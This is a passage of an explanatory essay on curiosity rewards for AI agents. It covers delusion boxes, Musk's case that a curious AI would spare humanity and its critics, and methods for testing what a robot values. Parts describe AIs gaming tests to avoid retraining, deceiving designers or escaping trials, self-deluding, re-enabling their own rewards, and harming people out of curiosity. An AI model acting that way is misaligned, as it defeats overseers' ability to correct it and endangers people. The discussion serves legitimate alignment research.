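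An entropy-seeking agent gets the surprise reward, written here as −log₂ ξ(e), for each observation. This works well if no candidate world contains any randomness, because an observation can then be uncertain only if the candidates disagree about it. If the candidates do contain randomness, the agent can prefer watching random events to finding out which candidate is true. Suppose the robot has two equally likely candidates, which differ only in whether a door hides a cupboard or a staircase, and both contain the screen of eight coins. Opening the door earns 1 bit and watching the screen earns 8, so the robot watches the screen.

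An information-seeking agent gets a reward for information gain, measured here as the drop in its uncertainty about which world it is in:

u = H(w before) − H(w after)

Here H is the entropy of the weights, which is 1 bit for two equally likely worlds and 0 when the agent is certain. Opening the door still earns 1 bit. The coins earn nothing, because both candidates predict them equally well and so the weights don't change. *AIXIjs* (2017) tested both kinds of agent on a grid with a source of noise next to the starting square. The entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

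Over a lifetime, the drops in uncertainty add up to the agent's starting uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. The agent can't change its starting uncertainty, so gaining the most information is the same as finishing with the least uncertainty. This agent therefore behaves like one that values having understanding at the end of its life, even though it is rewarded for each discovery. This is true only if it never forgets and doesn't discount future rewards.

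It also has no reason to simplify its surroundings, because it wants to know which world it is in, including what would have happened if it had acted differently. If the attic contains a locked box, the candidate worlds differ in what the robot would find inside. Throwing the box away makes the attic easier to predict but rules out none of those worlds. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau warns against confusing knowledge-seeking with learning to predict all possible futures. A knowledge-seeker would see no value in a trap where every observation was the same whatever it did, but an agent that wanted to predict all possible futures might jump in, since it could then predict perfectly.

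Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, prove that the information-seeking agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The proofs assume an idealised agent that plans perfectly and has the true world on its list of possible worlds from the start. No computer can exactly run the version that considers every computable world. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that a program could approximate a nearly optimal version for a limited planning horizon. The program's answers would eventually settle, but nobody could tell when they had.

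The house robot's behavior therefore depends largely on how its concept of understanding formed. If understanding means knowing what will happen next, the cupboard with five familiar things is ideal, but if it means knowing what would happen under other conditions, the robot has to leave the cupboard and explore.

### A box that feeds the agent false observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

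An agent that wants reward would set the box to show the maximum reward forever. An agent that wants to predict correctly would set it to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, as soon as it thought the box more likely than not to exist. A knowledge-seeker would learn nothing from the zeros, because they would look the same in every world that contains a box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best knowledge-seeker would not use the box consistently, which doesn't rule out occasional use.

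They present this as an informal argument, not a theorem, and assume that the agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to know about the box. The knowledge-seeker in the argument is an early version that seeks entropy and was designed for worlds without randomness. Orseau told MIRI that this agent's attraction to noise might count as self-delusion. If the box could produce real randomness, only the information-seeking version would have a clear reason to leave it alone.

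Orseau's basic reason for trusting knowledge-seekers is that an agent can't surprise itself with new knowledge, since it already knows what it would put into the box. This reasoning depends on unlimited computing. A real robot can write a program without knowing what the program will output, so it could fill the box with puzzles of its own making, much as a robot that valued compression progress could build a cipher machine.

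Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. The knowledge-seeker now has a reason to protect itself, because a damaged agent would choose its experiments badly. But survival alone isn't enough, since it still has to explore and learn. The predictor's choice is harder because it needs to know what is happening outside the box to stay safe, but looking outside means making mistakes. Even an agent that wants only an unchanging view may therefore want to remove whatever could interrupt that view.

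### Wanting to feel that it understands

In training, the robot usually feels that it understands something when it does understand it, so it could learn to value the feeling instead of the understanding. It would then behave much like Ring and Orseau's predictor. It could use the delusion box, settle on a simple theory and avoid anything that might refute it, or edit its own software to report high confidence.

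One way to tell whether the robot values understanding or the feeling of understanding is to offer it a pill, or the software equivalent, that would make it feel that it understood quantum mechanics without teaching it any. The robot judges the offer by what it believes now, so it expects to be ignorant afterwards. It will refuse if it values understanding, but if it values the feeling, it will accept despite knowing that the feeling will be false.

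A reward for learning progress gives some protection, because false confidence usually leads to failed predictions. Each time the robot feels sure of a theory that doesn't work, it gets no reward, and feeling sure loses some of its value to the robot. The protection is weakest for theories the robot never tests in training, which may include most of its theories about the distant past or about what people think.

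### The danger of exploring everything

Thorough exploration can destroy the agent doing it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a version of this for agents that want reward and are guaranteed, in the long run, to do as well as possible in any environment in a very broad class. An action that has always turned out badly might turn out well next time, so such an agent has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. Eventually, every conceivable event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which in the real world would mean losing a lot of its power.

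The proof assumes the agent never reaches a "heaven" in which it is certain of near-maximal reward forever, because it could then safely stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say their results cover every existing agent with this kind of guarantee, whether or not the assumption holds. One such agent, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more often when it expects to learn more.

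The danger can build up even when each experiment looks fairly safe. If each untried action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them and a 0.7% chance of surviving five thousand.

A robot that values understanding can skip a dangerous experiment, because it can weigh what the experiment would teach it against what it could no longer learn if it were destroyed. Suppose pulling an unmarked switch would teach it 3 bits but has a 10% chance of destroying it before it learns anything. If the robot expects to learn another 100 bits elsewhere, pulling the switch gains it 2.7 bits on average and loses it 10, so it leaves the switch alone. Once only 20 bits remain elsewhere, the expected loss falls to 2 bits and it pulls the switch. It would therefore tend to save its most dangerous experiments for last. But it can postpone only the experiments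 it suspects are dangerous, and early on it may not know enough to suspect many.

The calculation also covers only dangers to the robot. The robot has no reason to avoid a switch that might kill the owner unless it cares about the owner or still expects to learn something from them.

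## Whether a curious AI would keep people because they are interesting

An AI that expects to go on learning from people has a reason to keep them alive. Elon Musk has based a plan for AI safety on this idea. When he introduced the AI company xAI in July 2023, with the stated goal of understanding the universe, he said that a maximally curious and truthful AI was probably the safest kind because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than people (Fortune, 2023). Dezeen quotes him calling this approach "the best thing that I can come up with". He preferred it to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

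Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it is curious and continues to exist, so it would want intelligence to spread. It would also want to know where humanity was heading, and it could find out only if humanity continued. If it got rid of people, it would gain a tiny number of extra robots, identical to those it already had, and lose the information that people carry. Musk didn't expect people to stay in charge, and compared them to chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but have given protected zones. He said that these were "only probabilities".

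Musk repeated this argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that aired in October 2026. In 虎嗅网's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he argues that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, containing far more information than a dead universe.

Schmidhuber's view is similar but comes with a time limit. He expects AIs to be interested in people at least until they understand them.

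### Four premises

It is a long way from "people are interesting" to "the AI would look after them". The argument needs four premises:

1. Training gives the AI the kind of curiosity its designers intended.
2. People interest it more than anything else it could make with the same resources.
3. People interest it most when they are alive, free and unharmed.
4. Its interest in them doesn't run out.

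Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, should give all four together about 41%. That is the chance that curiosity alone would protect people. Their chance of surviving could be higher, because an AI might spare them for some other reason.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered Musk within days and disputed every premise. In short, he argued that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies.

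### Whether the AI would have the right kind of curiosity

Alexander imagines a company that rewards an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. But perhaps it wants to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could then be certain of every fact about the empty space left behind. Or perhaps it is curious only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children, because new people would make the world more complicated. Both AIs are large-scale versions of the robot that throws out whatever it doesn't understand.

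Musk also chose curiosity because he feared that an AI taught to be good could easily flip into its opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens, and points out that a curious AI could flip too and prefer moon dust to cities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think xAI has already shown how hard it is to give an AI the right desires. Their example, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is xAI's chatbot Grok. After xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that a written instruction can misfire, but weaker evidence about what an AI would learn from a curiosity reward, since the instruction wasn't one.

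In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily be curious, so designers can't count on getting curiosity without installing it. A capable mind does have to investigate things, but it can do so by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out. Suppose it notices an odd patch of soil. Digging takes one minute, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding something worth 5,000 minutes. The average gain is five minutes, so it digs, whether or not it enjoys digging. It could even set aside time for oddities with no obvious use, having noticed that these sometimes turn out to be useful.

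Such a mind would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare doing so to taking a drug that makes you delight in opening car doors. You already open them whenever you need to get into a car, and the drug might leave you opening and closing them all day. They think an AI that began with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation, and then it wouldn't waste time on puzzle games.

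Their argument works well against the hope that curiosity will arise on its own. It is weaker when a designer trains for curiosity on purpose. They accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about information, though they doubt these would closely resemble human curiosity. Switching to the calculation makes sense for an AI that mostly wants other things, but an AI that already valued discovery as an end would lose something it wanted.

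Of the candidate values, understanding is the closest to what Musk describes, but a progress reward probably favours discovery.

### More interesting than what?

Musk compared people with rocks. Patel objected that the AI would have other options, and that people may be less interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk replied that robots will do most of the colonising of the galaxy, but that many copies of the same robot add little of interest.

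This reply depends on how quickly the AI's interest in other things falls off. Let V(x) be the interest it can get by using x units of resources on things other than people. It should keep people if

H > V(R) − V(R − c)

where H is the interest it gets from people, R is everything it has, and c is what people use up. The right-hand side is how much more interest it would get by taking the people's share as well.

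An AI that has spread through the solar system might need only a tiny share of its resources to keep people. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. If the AI had used all the rest to build identical robots, it would learn almost nothing from building a few more, so even a mild interest in people would be enough for it to keep them.

But the AI wouldn't have to build identical robots. Patel suggested a million different kinds, and Alexander suggests sentient lizard-people. If there is always something new to make, the last unit of resources is worth as much as the first, and it no longer helps people that they use so little. They survive only if they are more interesting per unit of sunlight than the best alternative use of it. The comparison is also much less favourable to people early on, when the AI is confined to the Earth and they are using a large part of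 what it could have.

An AI that valued unpredictability would get more of it from a random-number generator than people would provide. One that valued newness could design creatures nobody had ever seen. One that valued compression progress for its own sake would get more of it from a cipher machine.

One good argument for keeping people is that they have a great deal of structure that is hard to copy. Static contains more bits than a family does, but it has no structure to discover, whereas a family's genes, brains, language, recipes and old quarrels each help to explain the others. If an AI designed a species of lizard-people, it would know much about them before it began studying them, while people come from about four billion years of evolution that the AI had no part in. The AI could let chance design the lizard-people, but it would then have to wait for them to develop a history.

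This reply is strongest if the AI wants to understand the world as it already is. Lizard-people would give such an AI more to understand, but they wouldn't answer its questions about humans. The reply fails if the AI doesn't care what its discoveries are about.

### Alive, free and unharmed

An AI that found people fascinating might still not be interested in what we value about ourselves. Alexander asks what would happen if the most complex thing about us were how our fingerprints form, while a few taste receptors explained our food culture. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

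Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths. That seems right if the AI doesn't care which truths it learns. But if it wants to know how free people live, it has to leave some people free. Experiments can't replace observing them, just as watching caged wolves can't show a zoologist what wild ones do.

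An AI curious about people in general would have a reason to keep only a small fraction of them. To estimate what share of people would make a certain choice to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs a random sample of about 9,600. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 960,000, the population of a small country, while Earth has more than eight billion people. Curiosity would be a reason to keep everybody only if the AI wanted to know how each individual life turned out.

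Musk's comparison with chimpanzees fits this fairly well. Chimpanzees have reserves, but they are endangered, and for decades scientists also kept them in laboratories, partly out of curiosity. The reserves exist in large part because people don't want chimpanzees to suffer or disappear. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best people could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to expand.

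An interested AI would not necessarily want people to be happy, either. Isaacson asked whether staying rich in information was a survival strategy for humanity, and in the translation by 虎嗅网 Musk agreed that one could put it that way. He added that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it would probably shut down dull simulations first. If survival depended on being interesting, people would have to keep their audience entertained, and a long peace might be less interesting than a war. Alexander notes that the AI might also find suffering more interesting than flourishing.

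### How long the interest would last

In Schmidhuber's theory, a thing is interesting only while the observer is getting better at describing it. If curiosity is all that protects people from an AI, that protection lasts only until the AI understands them.

A curious AI could have reason to stop studying people long before it understood everything about them. Suppose the first century of study is worth 1, each later century is worth half as much as the one before, and other uses of the same resources are always worth 0.01 per century. By the eighth century, studying people is worth 1/128, or about 0.008, so the AI does better to use the resources for something else.

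Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind that wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice, and then turn all the others into the best kind it found. They don't expect a real AI to want cheesecake. The example shows that a mind can need variety for a very long time without valuing it for its own sake. An AI that studied people only as a means would likewise drop them once it had learned what it needed.

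Musk would answer that people keep inventing languages, sciences and kinds of music, so there may always be more to understand about them. This could keep an AI that valued understanding interested for a very long time. However, an AI that was better at prediction might see most new songs as small variations on old ones. An AI that wanted its understanding to stay complete could also find it easier to stop people from changing than to keep up with them.

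Another reply is that killing people is irreversible, and an AI that no longer finds them interesting may be wrong about what it will want to know later. Suppose that keeping people means giving up 1 unit of other discoveries per century, and that each century there is a 1% chance of a question worth 1,000 units that only living people could answer. Keeping them then yields 10 units per century on average, so the AI should keep them even if they don't interest it now. The ideal information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps for much the same reason.

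This is probably the best reason a purely curious AI would have for sparing people, but it too protects only some of them. If the AI could answer 99% of such questions using genomes, brain scans and a colony of ten thousand people, everyone else together would be worth only 0.1 units a century. Keeping them would take nearly all the resources needed to keep humanity, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

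The table shows how each candidate value fares, with a row for each of the two kinds of understanding.

| What the AI values | 1. Intended curiosity? | 2. People beat the alternatives? | 3. Alive, free and unharmed? | 4. Interest lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | No | No, it can make new kinds of creature | No, disasters are new too | Only while people do new kinds of things |
| Unpredictability | No | No, random numbers are cheaper | Perhaps free, but not unharmed | Fades as it learns to predict them |
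| Discovery | Close | Only if it cares what it discovers | No, experiments can harm people | No, it ends with understanding |
| Understanding, as predicting what comes next | Close | No, people are hard to predict | No, fixed routines suit it better | No, a world without people is easier |
| Understanding, as knowing how people would act in other conditions | Yes | Plausibly | For a sample of them | Perhaps, while people keep changing |

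### Curiosity as one value among several

The argument changes if the AI also cares about people for their own sake. Musk increasingly describes curiosity as one of several values for AI. ThePrint reports that he wants AI to be grounded in "truth, beauty, and curiosity". In a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, he says he wants people to instil freedom of action, thought and speech in AI, and speaks approvingly of a proposal that AI should maximise humanity's collective freedom of action. He also wants people to remain as a backstop, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is.

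Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan. If an AI could leave the Earth its sunlight by giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, even a weak concern for people might be enough to save them. But then that concern would be most of what protected them, and it isn't obvious that curiosity would help.

Byrnes argues that curiosity in an AI would do harm. He imagines that he is inside a burning house and an AI is outside. The AI cares about his welfare, but it is also very curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, so it is torn. An AI without that curiosity would simply try to get him out. It would still look for information it needed to save him, such as where the stairs are.

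Byrnes still thinks that an AI probably needs a curiosity reward early in training, but that a capable AI could do without it. He compares this to a chess program, which doesn't need a built-in reward for protecting its queen because it can learn that losing the queen usually loses the game.

How much harm curiosity does depends on how strong it is compared with the AI's other values. If Byrnes's life is worth 100 to the AI and watching the fire is worth 3, the AI rescues him. But unless the value it places on learning has an upper limit, some experiment on people might teach it so much that it would put the knowledge above their welfare. Curiosity could also protect people. An AI whose only other value was total happiness might want to replace people with some happier creature, and an interest in human history would give it a reason not to.

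Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible and, if it started vivisecting people, order it to stop. An AI that was curious from the beginning would have no reason to obey. His proposal depends on training an AI to follow orders reliably, which he admits nobody yet knows how to do, and it leaves open who should give the orders. Musk chose curiosity partly to avoid imposing anyone's morality on an AI. But Alexander points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and couldn't reverse that choice if it went badly.

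## Testing and shaping which concept is valued

How a curious AI would treat people depends on which concept it came to value, so a designer should identify that concept while the agent is still a house robot. One way is to offer the robot choices that it would make differently depending on which concept it values.

### Four choices

Suppose the robot can either watch a screen that shows pictures in random order or work on a puzzle box that it can solve but hasn't yet. It has seen the pictures many times and passed the box every day, so newness shouldn't affect its choice. Someone then offers to tell it the rule behind the box. After learning the rule, it can either keep the rule or erase it and solve the box again. Finally, someone puts a complicated machine in the hallway, and the robot can study it or strip it down until it is simple.

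| What the robot values | Screen or puzzle? | Told the rule or works it out? | Keeps the rule or erases it? | Studies the machine or simplifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | No preference, both are familiar | No preference | Keeps it, since the box would still be an old one | Whichever it has done less often |
| Unpredictability | Screen | Works it out, for the failed predictions on the way | Erases it | Neither, it leaves the machine complicated |
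| Discovery | Puzzle | Works it out | Erases it | Studies it |
| Understanding, as predicting what comes next | Puzzle | Told | Keeps it | Simplifies it |
| Understanding, as knowing how things would behave in other conditions | Puzzle | Told | Keeps it | Studies it |

The row for discovery assumes that the robot wants to find things out itself and doesn't mind finding out the same thing twice. No single choice is enough to identify what the robot values. Unpredictability and discovery lead to the same picks in the two middle choices, and only the choice involving the machine distinguishes the two kinds of understanding. A robot that picked at random would match the whole discovery row one time in sixteen, so the designer should repeat the choices and test several robots trained from different random seeds.

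*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the choice between screen and puzzle. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In one, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays dark. In the other, the display stays active, showing digits and colours according to a random rule the agent already knows. If the agent chooses to learn about the alarm, it misses nothing, because it can use the rule to generate display pictures on its own. If it chooses the display, it can't make up for the missing answer, because an alarm that hasn't rung yet might still ring later.

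They prove that the behaviour that earns the most reward for surprise always skips the question, as does the behaviour that earns the most from a count-based reward over 64 steps or more. These proofs are about rewards and don't show what a trained agent would value. The machine would be a good way to test that, because there is nothing to learn from the display.

### Running the tests

The robot's choices show what it values only if it makes them after training, with the curiosity reward withheld. While the reward is still coming in, the robot may go to the screen only because it has learned that doing so brings reward. *Specific Machine Curiosity* (Ady, 2023) presents Curiosity Bandits, a family of test environments in which an experimenter can change the curiosity method and keep the learning algorithm and surroundings the same. This is the right control for comparing rewards, but to compare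 values the experimenter would also have to give all the agents the same unrewarded choices after training.

If the robot's value function keeps updating while the reward is withheld, each trial teaches the robot to care a little less about what it chose, so the test weakens the preference it is measuring. The designer should therefore freeze the value function or restore the robot from a saved copy before each trial. The world-model has to keep learning so that the robot can solve the puzzle. The robot also needs to know what each option leads to before it chooses.

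Habit can still look like a value. A robot that spent its training in the study may go there only because it always turns left at the stairs. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 essay *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* describes how psychologists check for habit in mice. They change the reward at the end of a maze and see whether the mouse switches plans straight away or only after reaching the end several times. The designer could run a similar test by swapping the screen and the puzzle, telling the robot, and watching where it goes first.

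The robot may also want information only as a means, like the AI that looks for surprises because they help it invent a solar cell. To test this, the designer could tell the robot that the box is going to the dump tonight and see whether it still wants the rule. But such a robot might still want the rule if it has a general policy of learning things in case they turn out to be useful. The designer could also require the robot to give up battery charge to learn the rule. If it gives up more charge than the rule could ever save it, usefulness is a poor explanation for why it wants the rule.

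An agent that recognises the test is the hardest to deal with. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes how researchers usually fix an agent. They train it, see what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off, change something and try again. A good enough planner will expect this. If the robot loves static and knows that its designers retrain robots that do, it has a reason to choose the puzzle for now. Choosing the puzzle is then only weak evidence that it values what the designers intended. A robot that picks the screen even though the puzzle would have avoided retraining probably does like the screen. Reading the value function directly would help, but it may not match what the agent does. In CoinRun, the value function favoured the wall while the agent's behaviour favoured moving right.

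### Training cases in which the concepts come apart

If the designer doesn't like the result, they can train the next robot in situations like these with the reward on. This changes which concept best predicts the reward, and so which one training reinforces. The evidence comes from game-playing agents that pursued coins and cheese. Including a small share of levels that separated the possible goals was often enough, and an even smaller share was often enough when a program picked levels by regret, meaning how far the agent's reward fell short of the best possible.

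Noise can separate surprise from understanding, but not understanding from discovery. To separate those, the designer needs episodes in which someone tells the robot the answer, and others in which the robot loses or keeps an answer it already has. A progress reward is the same whether the robot reads a rule or works it out, so manuals in the training house should weaken any attachment to working things out unaided. But the robot gets no reward for keeping a rule, so a progress reward can't train it to value keeping one, whichever cases the designer selects. The designer would need a different reward, perhaps for correct answers about things the robot learned weeks ago, including what would happen if someone closed a valve.

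The robot might then learn to value passing quizzes. It might also learn something narrower than the designer intended, such as ignoring one particular screen. A choice the robot has been trained on no longer works well as a test, so the designer has to keep some kinds of noise and puzzles out of training.

### The choice and timing of the reward

More training can't fix a reward that is highest for the wrong behaviour, as with surprise and the alarm machine. Information gain does better. Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly more informative way of acting always has higher total information gain if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a nonzero probability, and later reward counts as much as earlier reward.

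Similar-looking formulas can lack this property. Suppose a lock has 16 equally likely settings. The robot can read the setting in a manual, which gives it 4 bits, or get three yes-or-no clues that each halve the possibilities, which give it 3 bits in total. A reward for information gain is therefore higher for the manual. Viteri and colleagues also examine a reward that adds up how much the probability of each possibility changes at each step. Under that reward, each clue earns 1, for a total of 3, while the manual earns 1.875. A robot trained on it could come to like getting its answers in stages.

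*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) finds that one curiosity reward equals information gain minus a residual, while another equals information gain plus an extra term. In a simulation simple enough to calculate every term, the terms added up exactly to the rewards. Training on the second reward could therefore partly reinforce whatever produces the extra term, and so affect what the agent comes to value.

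The designer can also charge the robot for losing knowledge, so that it gains nothing by erasing the boiler's rule and relearning it. Lidayan and colleagues study rewards of the form

F = γφ(new) − φ(old)

where φ is a score for the agent's situation and everything it has learned, before and after a step. If the rule adds 940 to the score and γ is 0.99, even keeping the rule costs 9.4 at every step, because γ shrinks the new score. Over an endless future these costs come to 940 after discounting, the same as erasing the rule at once. But the formula doesn't determine which concept gains value while the robot is still learning.

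Timing affects the credit more directly. A designer who prefers understanding to surprise could withhold the reward when the boiler roars and give it only once the robot's predictions have improved, or once it passes a check the next day. The check would screen out lucky guesses, but by then the robot may be in the hallway thinking about something else. The designer could replay the cellar episode to the robot as the reward arrives, much as the mice's brains recalled the taste of grape when they fell ill. It is unknown whether this would steer credit to a concept as abstract as understanding.

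### A separate value function for each drive

Designers commonly add the curiosity reward and the task reward together in a weighted sum, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The agent then learns one value for each plan, and nobody can tell from that number why the plan appeals to it. Byrnes proposes in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* to keep the rewards apart and train a value function for each. Temporal-difference learning works as before, once per reward, and the agent adds up the results only when it compares plans:

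V(plan) = w₁V₁(plan) + w₂V₂(plan) + …

Here V₁, V₂ and so on are the values from each drive, and the designer controls the weights w. Suppose the robot has drives for curiosity, following instructions and saving its battery, each with a weight of 1.

| Plan | Curiosity | Instructions | Battery | Total | Total without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the boiler apart | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
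| Tidy the kitchen | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | 3.5 | 3 |

The robot takes the boiler apart, just as it would with a single value function, but the designer can see that curiosity is the reason, even if the plan is many steps away from anything that earned a curiosity reward. If the designer sets the weight on curiosity to zero, the robot prefers the kitchen to the boiler the next time it compares them. Byrnes also suggests more cautious rules, such as rating a plan by its lowest value, so that the robot acts only when the plan scores well on every drive.

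Byrnes guesses that this would add only a few percent to the computation needed, since most of the network stays the same. Commenters pointed him to existing methods of this kind, and researchers already use similar ones to explain agents' choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits an agent's expected reward both by component and by when it will arrive. So engineers can build such value functions, but nobody has shown that their estimates stay reliable for the inventive plans of a very capable agent, which are unlike anything it has been rewarded for.

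The designer also can't tell from a high number in the curiosity column which concept produced it. The robot might want to take the boiler apart to understand it, or to hear what noises it makes. The designer could add columns for surprise and for progress, but if the robot has trained only on discoveries, both columns learn the same thing because the two rewards always arrive together. The method still requires contrasting cases, in which one reward arrives without the other.

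Some of the effects of curiosity also end up in other columns. If investigating things has often helped the robot follow instructions, the instructions column will assign positive value to investigating too. Changing the weights also doesn't change the robot's habits. Byrnes accepts that it would still think of things that used to satisfy its curiosity, and might do some of them automatically, but he expects it to find them unappealing as soon as it considers them.

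### Switching the reward off

In an ordinary agent with a single value function, the designer can only stop giving the reward. Byrnes thinks this would eventually make an AI more capable as well as safer. But even then, the learned value fades only where the agent encounters the thing it values, gets no reward, and updates.

Suppose the robot values new places at 0.94 when the reward stops. With the learning rates used earlier, each new room that brings no reward removes a quarter of the remaining value, leaving about 0.22 after five rooms and 0.05 after ten. But if the robot stays in a house it knows, the value remains at 0.94 until it enters a new room. Telling the robot that the reward is off won't lower the value much, for the same reason that Byrnes could know all about cocaine without wanting it.

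The fading also takes time to spread. Byrnes imagines an alien removing a person's desire for the admiration of people they look up to. The person tells a joke and everyone laughs, but the laughter feels like nothing. After a few more jokes they stop trying. Much later they stop watching football, never having realised they became a fan to fit in. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, the last step before the missing reward loses its value first, then the step before that. The first step of a ten-step routine may therefore keep its full value for about ten rounds.

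Other things can keep the value from fading at all. Exploring may still earn other rewards, which gives the robot good reason to continue, and an observer may wrongly conclude that switching off the curiosity reward failed. A robot that wanted to keep making discoveries could also turn its curiosity reward back on. Similarly, Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, to bring their rewards into line with what they want.

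### When to switch it off

Designers of today's agents set the strength and duration of a curiosity reward largely by trial and error. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) includes a task with a penalty in which agents without a curiosity bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with one reached it within a few thousand. When the researchers made the bonus about three times larger than the best value they had found, both network designs they tried failed completely. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports that agents did better, especially late in training, with a mechanism that kept the curiosity reward from shrinking too early.

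A bonus that stays on too long has costs as well. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can pull the trained agent away from the best solution, and recommends rewards that fade to zero by themselves once the agent understands its surroundings. Some designers reduce the bonus on a schedule instead. In *CURIO* (2026), its weight is

η = η₀ × max(α, ½[1 + cos(πτ/E)])

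where η₀ is the starting weight, τ counts rounds of training, E is the total number of rounds and α sets a floor. With 100 rounds and a floor of 0.1, the weight would halve by round 50, reach a tenth of its starting value at about round 80, and stay there. It never reaches zero.

Trial and error is fine when the designer can throw a failed agent away. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes worries that designers might also have to find the right moment for an AGI by trial and error, on systems that may be trying to deceive them and escape from the test. He has no good answer to this, though a secure place to run the trials would help.

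There may be no good time to turn the curiosity reward off. Byrnes argues that it has to stay on until the AI has learned that information is useful. But it should go off before the AI can stop its designers from removing a love of discovery. Both developments depend on the AI getting better at planning and at understanding its situation, and nothing guarantees that they will happen in that order.

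### Updating desires too much or too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) treats this as part of a more general problem. A brain-like AI would learn both about the world and what to want. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a belief but no new desire, while someone who tries a new activity and loves it gains a new desire. An AI must keep learning about the world to be useful, but its designer could pause the learning of desires.

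If the desires update too much, they come to fit the reward, including its loopholes, and if they update too little, the robot keeps whatever desires its early training happened to give it. Byrnes considers this dependence on the order of events a fairly minor problem, and worries more about what happens to a concept in situations unlike those in which it formed.

So far, when the robot has understood the boiler, it could predict and explain what the boiler did, which it had once found puzzling. Later, the robot might copy a working model of a boiler from another robot and be able to predict everything the boiler does without being able to explain any of it. Its training didn't settle whether that counts as understanding. A person in a similar position could consult their feelings about it, but if the designer has frozen the robot's desires, the robot can't learn from further reward which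 part of the concept mattered.

A robot can have both problems at once. It may have found a loophole in its household puzzles and still overvalue a kind of noise it hasn't met. Then there is no good time to stop all updates. Byrnes thinks it makes more sense to pause some updates and allow others, but he offers no solution.

Byrnes gives compassion as an example. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when people are physically present, and stops updating what it has learned when they aren't. Without that pause, a learner might unlearn compassion for a friend who is far away. *Reward Function Design* gives the case of a big spider in the room. If only the sight of it brings a bad reward, the learner can close its eyes, feel better, and gradually learn that unseen spiders are fine. People don't learn this, in his account, because a learned detector also responds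 to the thought of the spider and triggers the bad reward itself. But such a reaction can be very hard to correct, and someone with a strong fear of spiders may keep it through thousands of harmless encounters.

The house robot's designer could let the curiosity reward change its desires only after a separate test confirmed that the robot had learned something. Progress that appeared only in the robot's own measurements would then not change its desires. But those desires would depend on the test, so the robot could also come to value exploiting any flaw in it.
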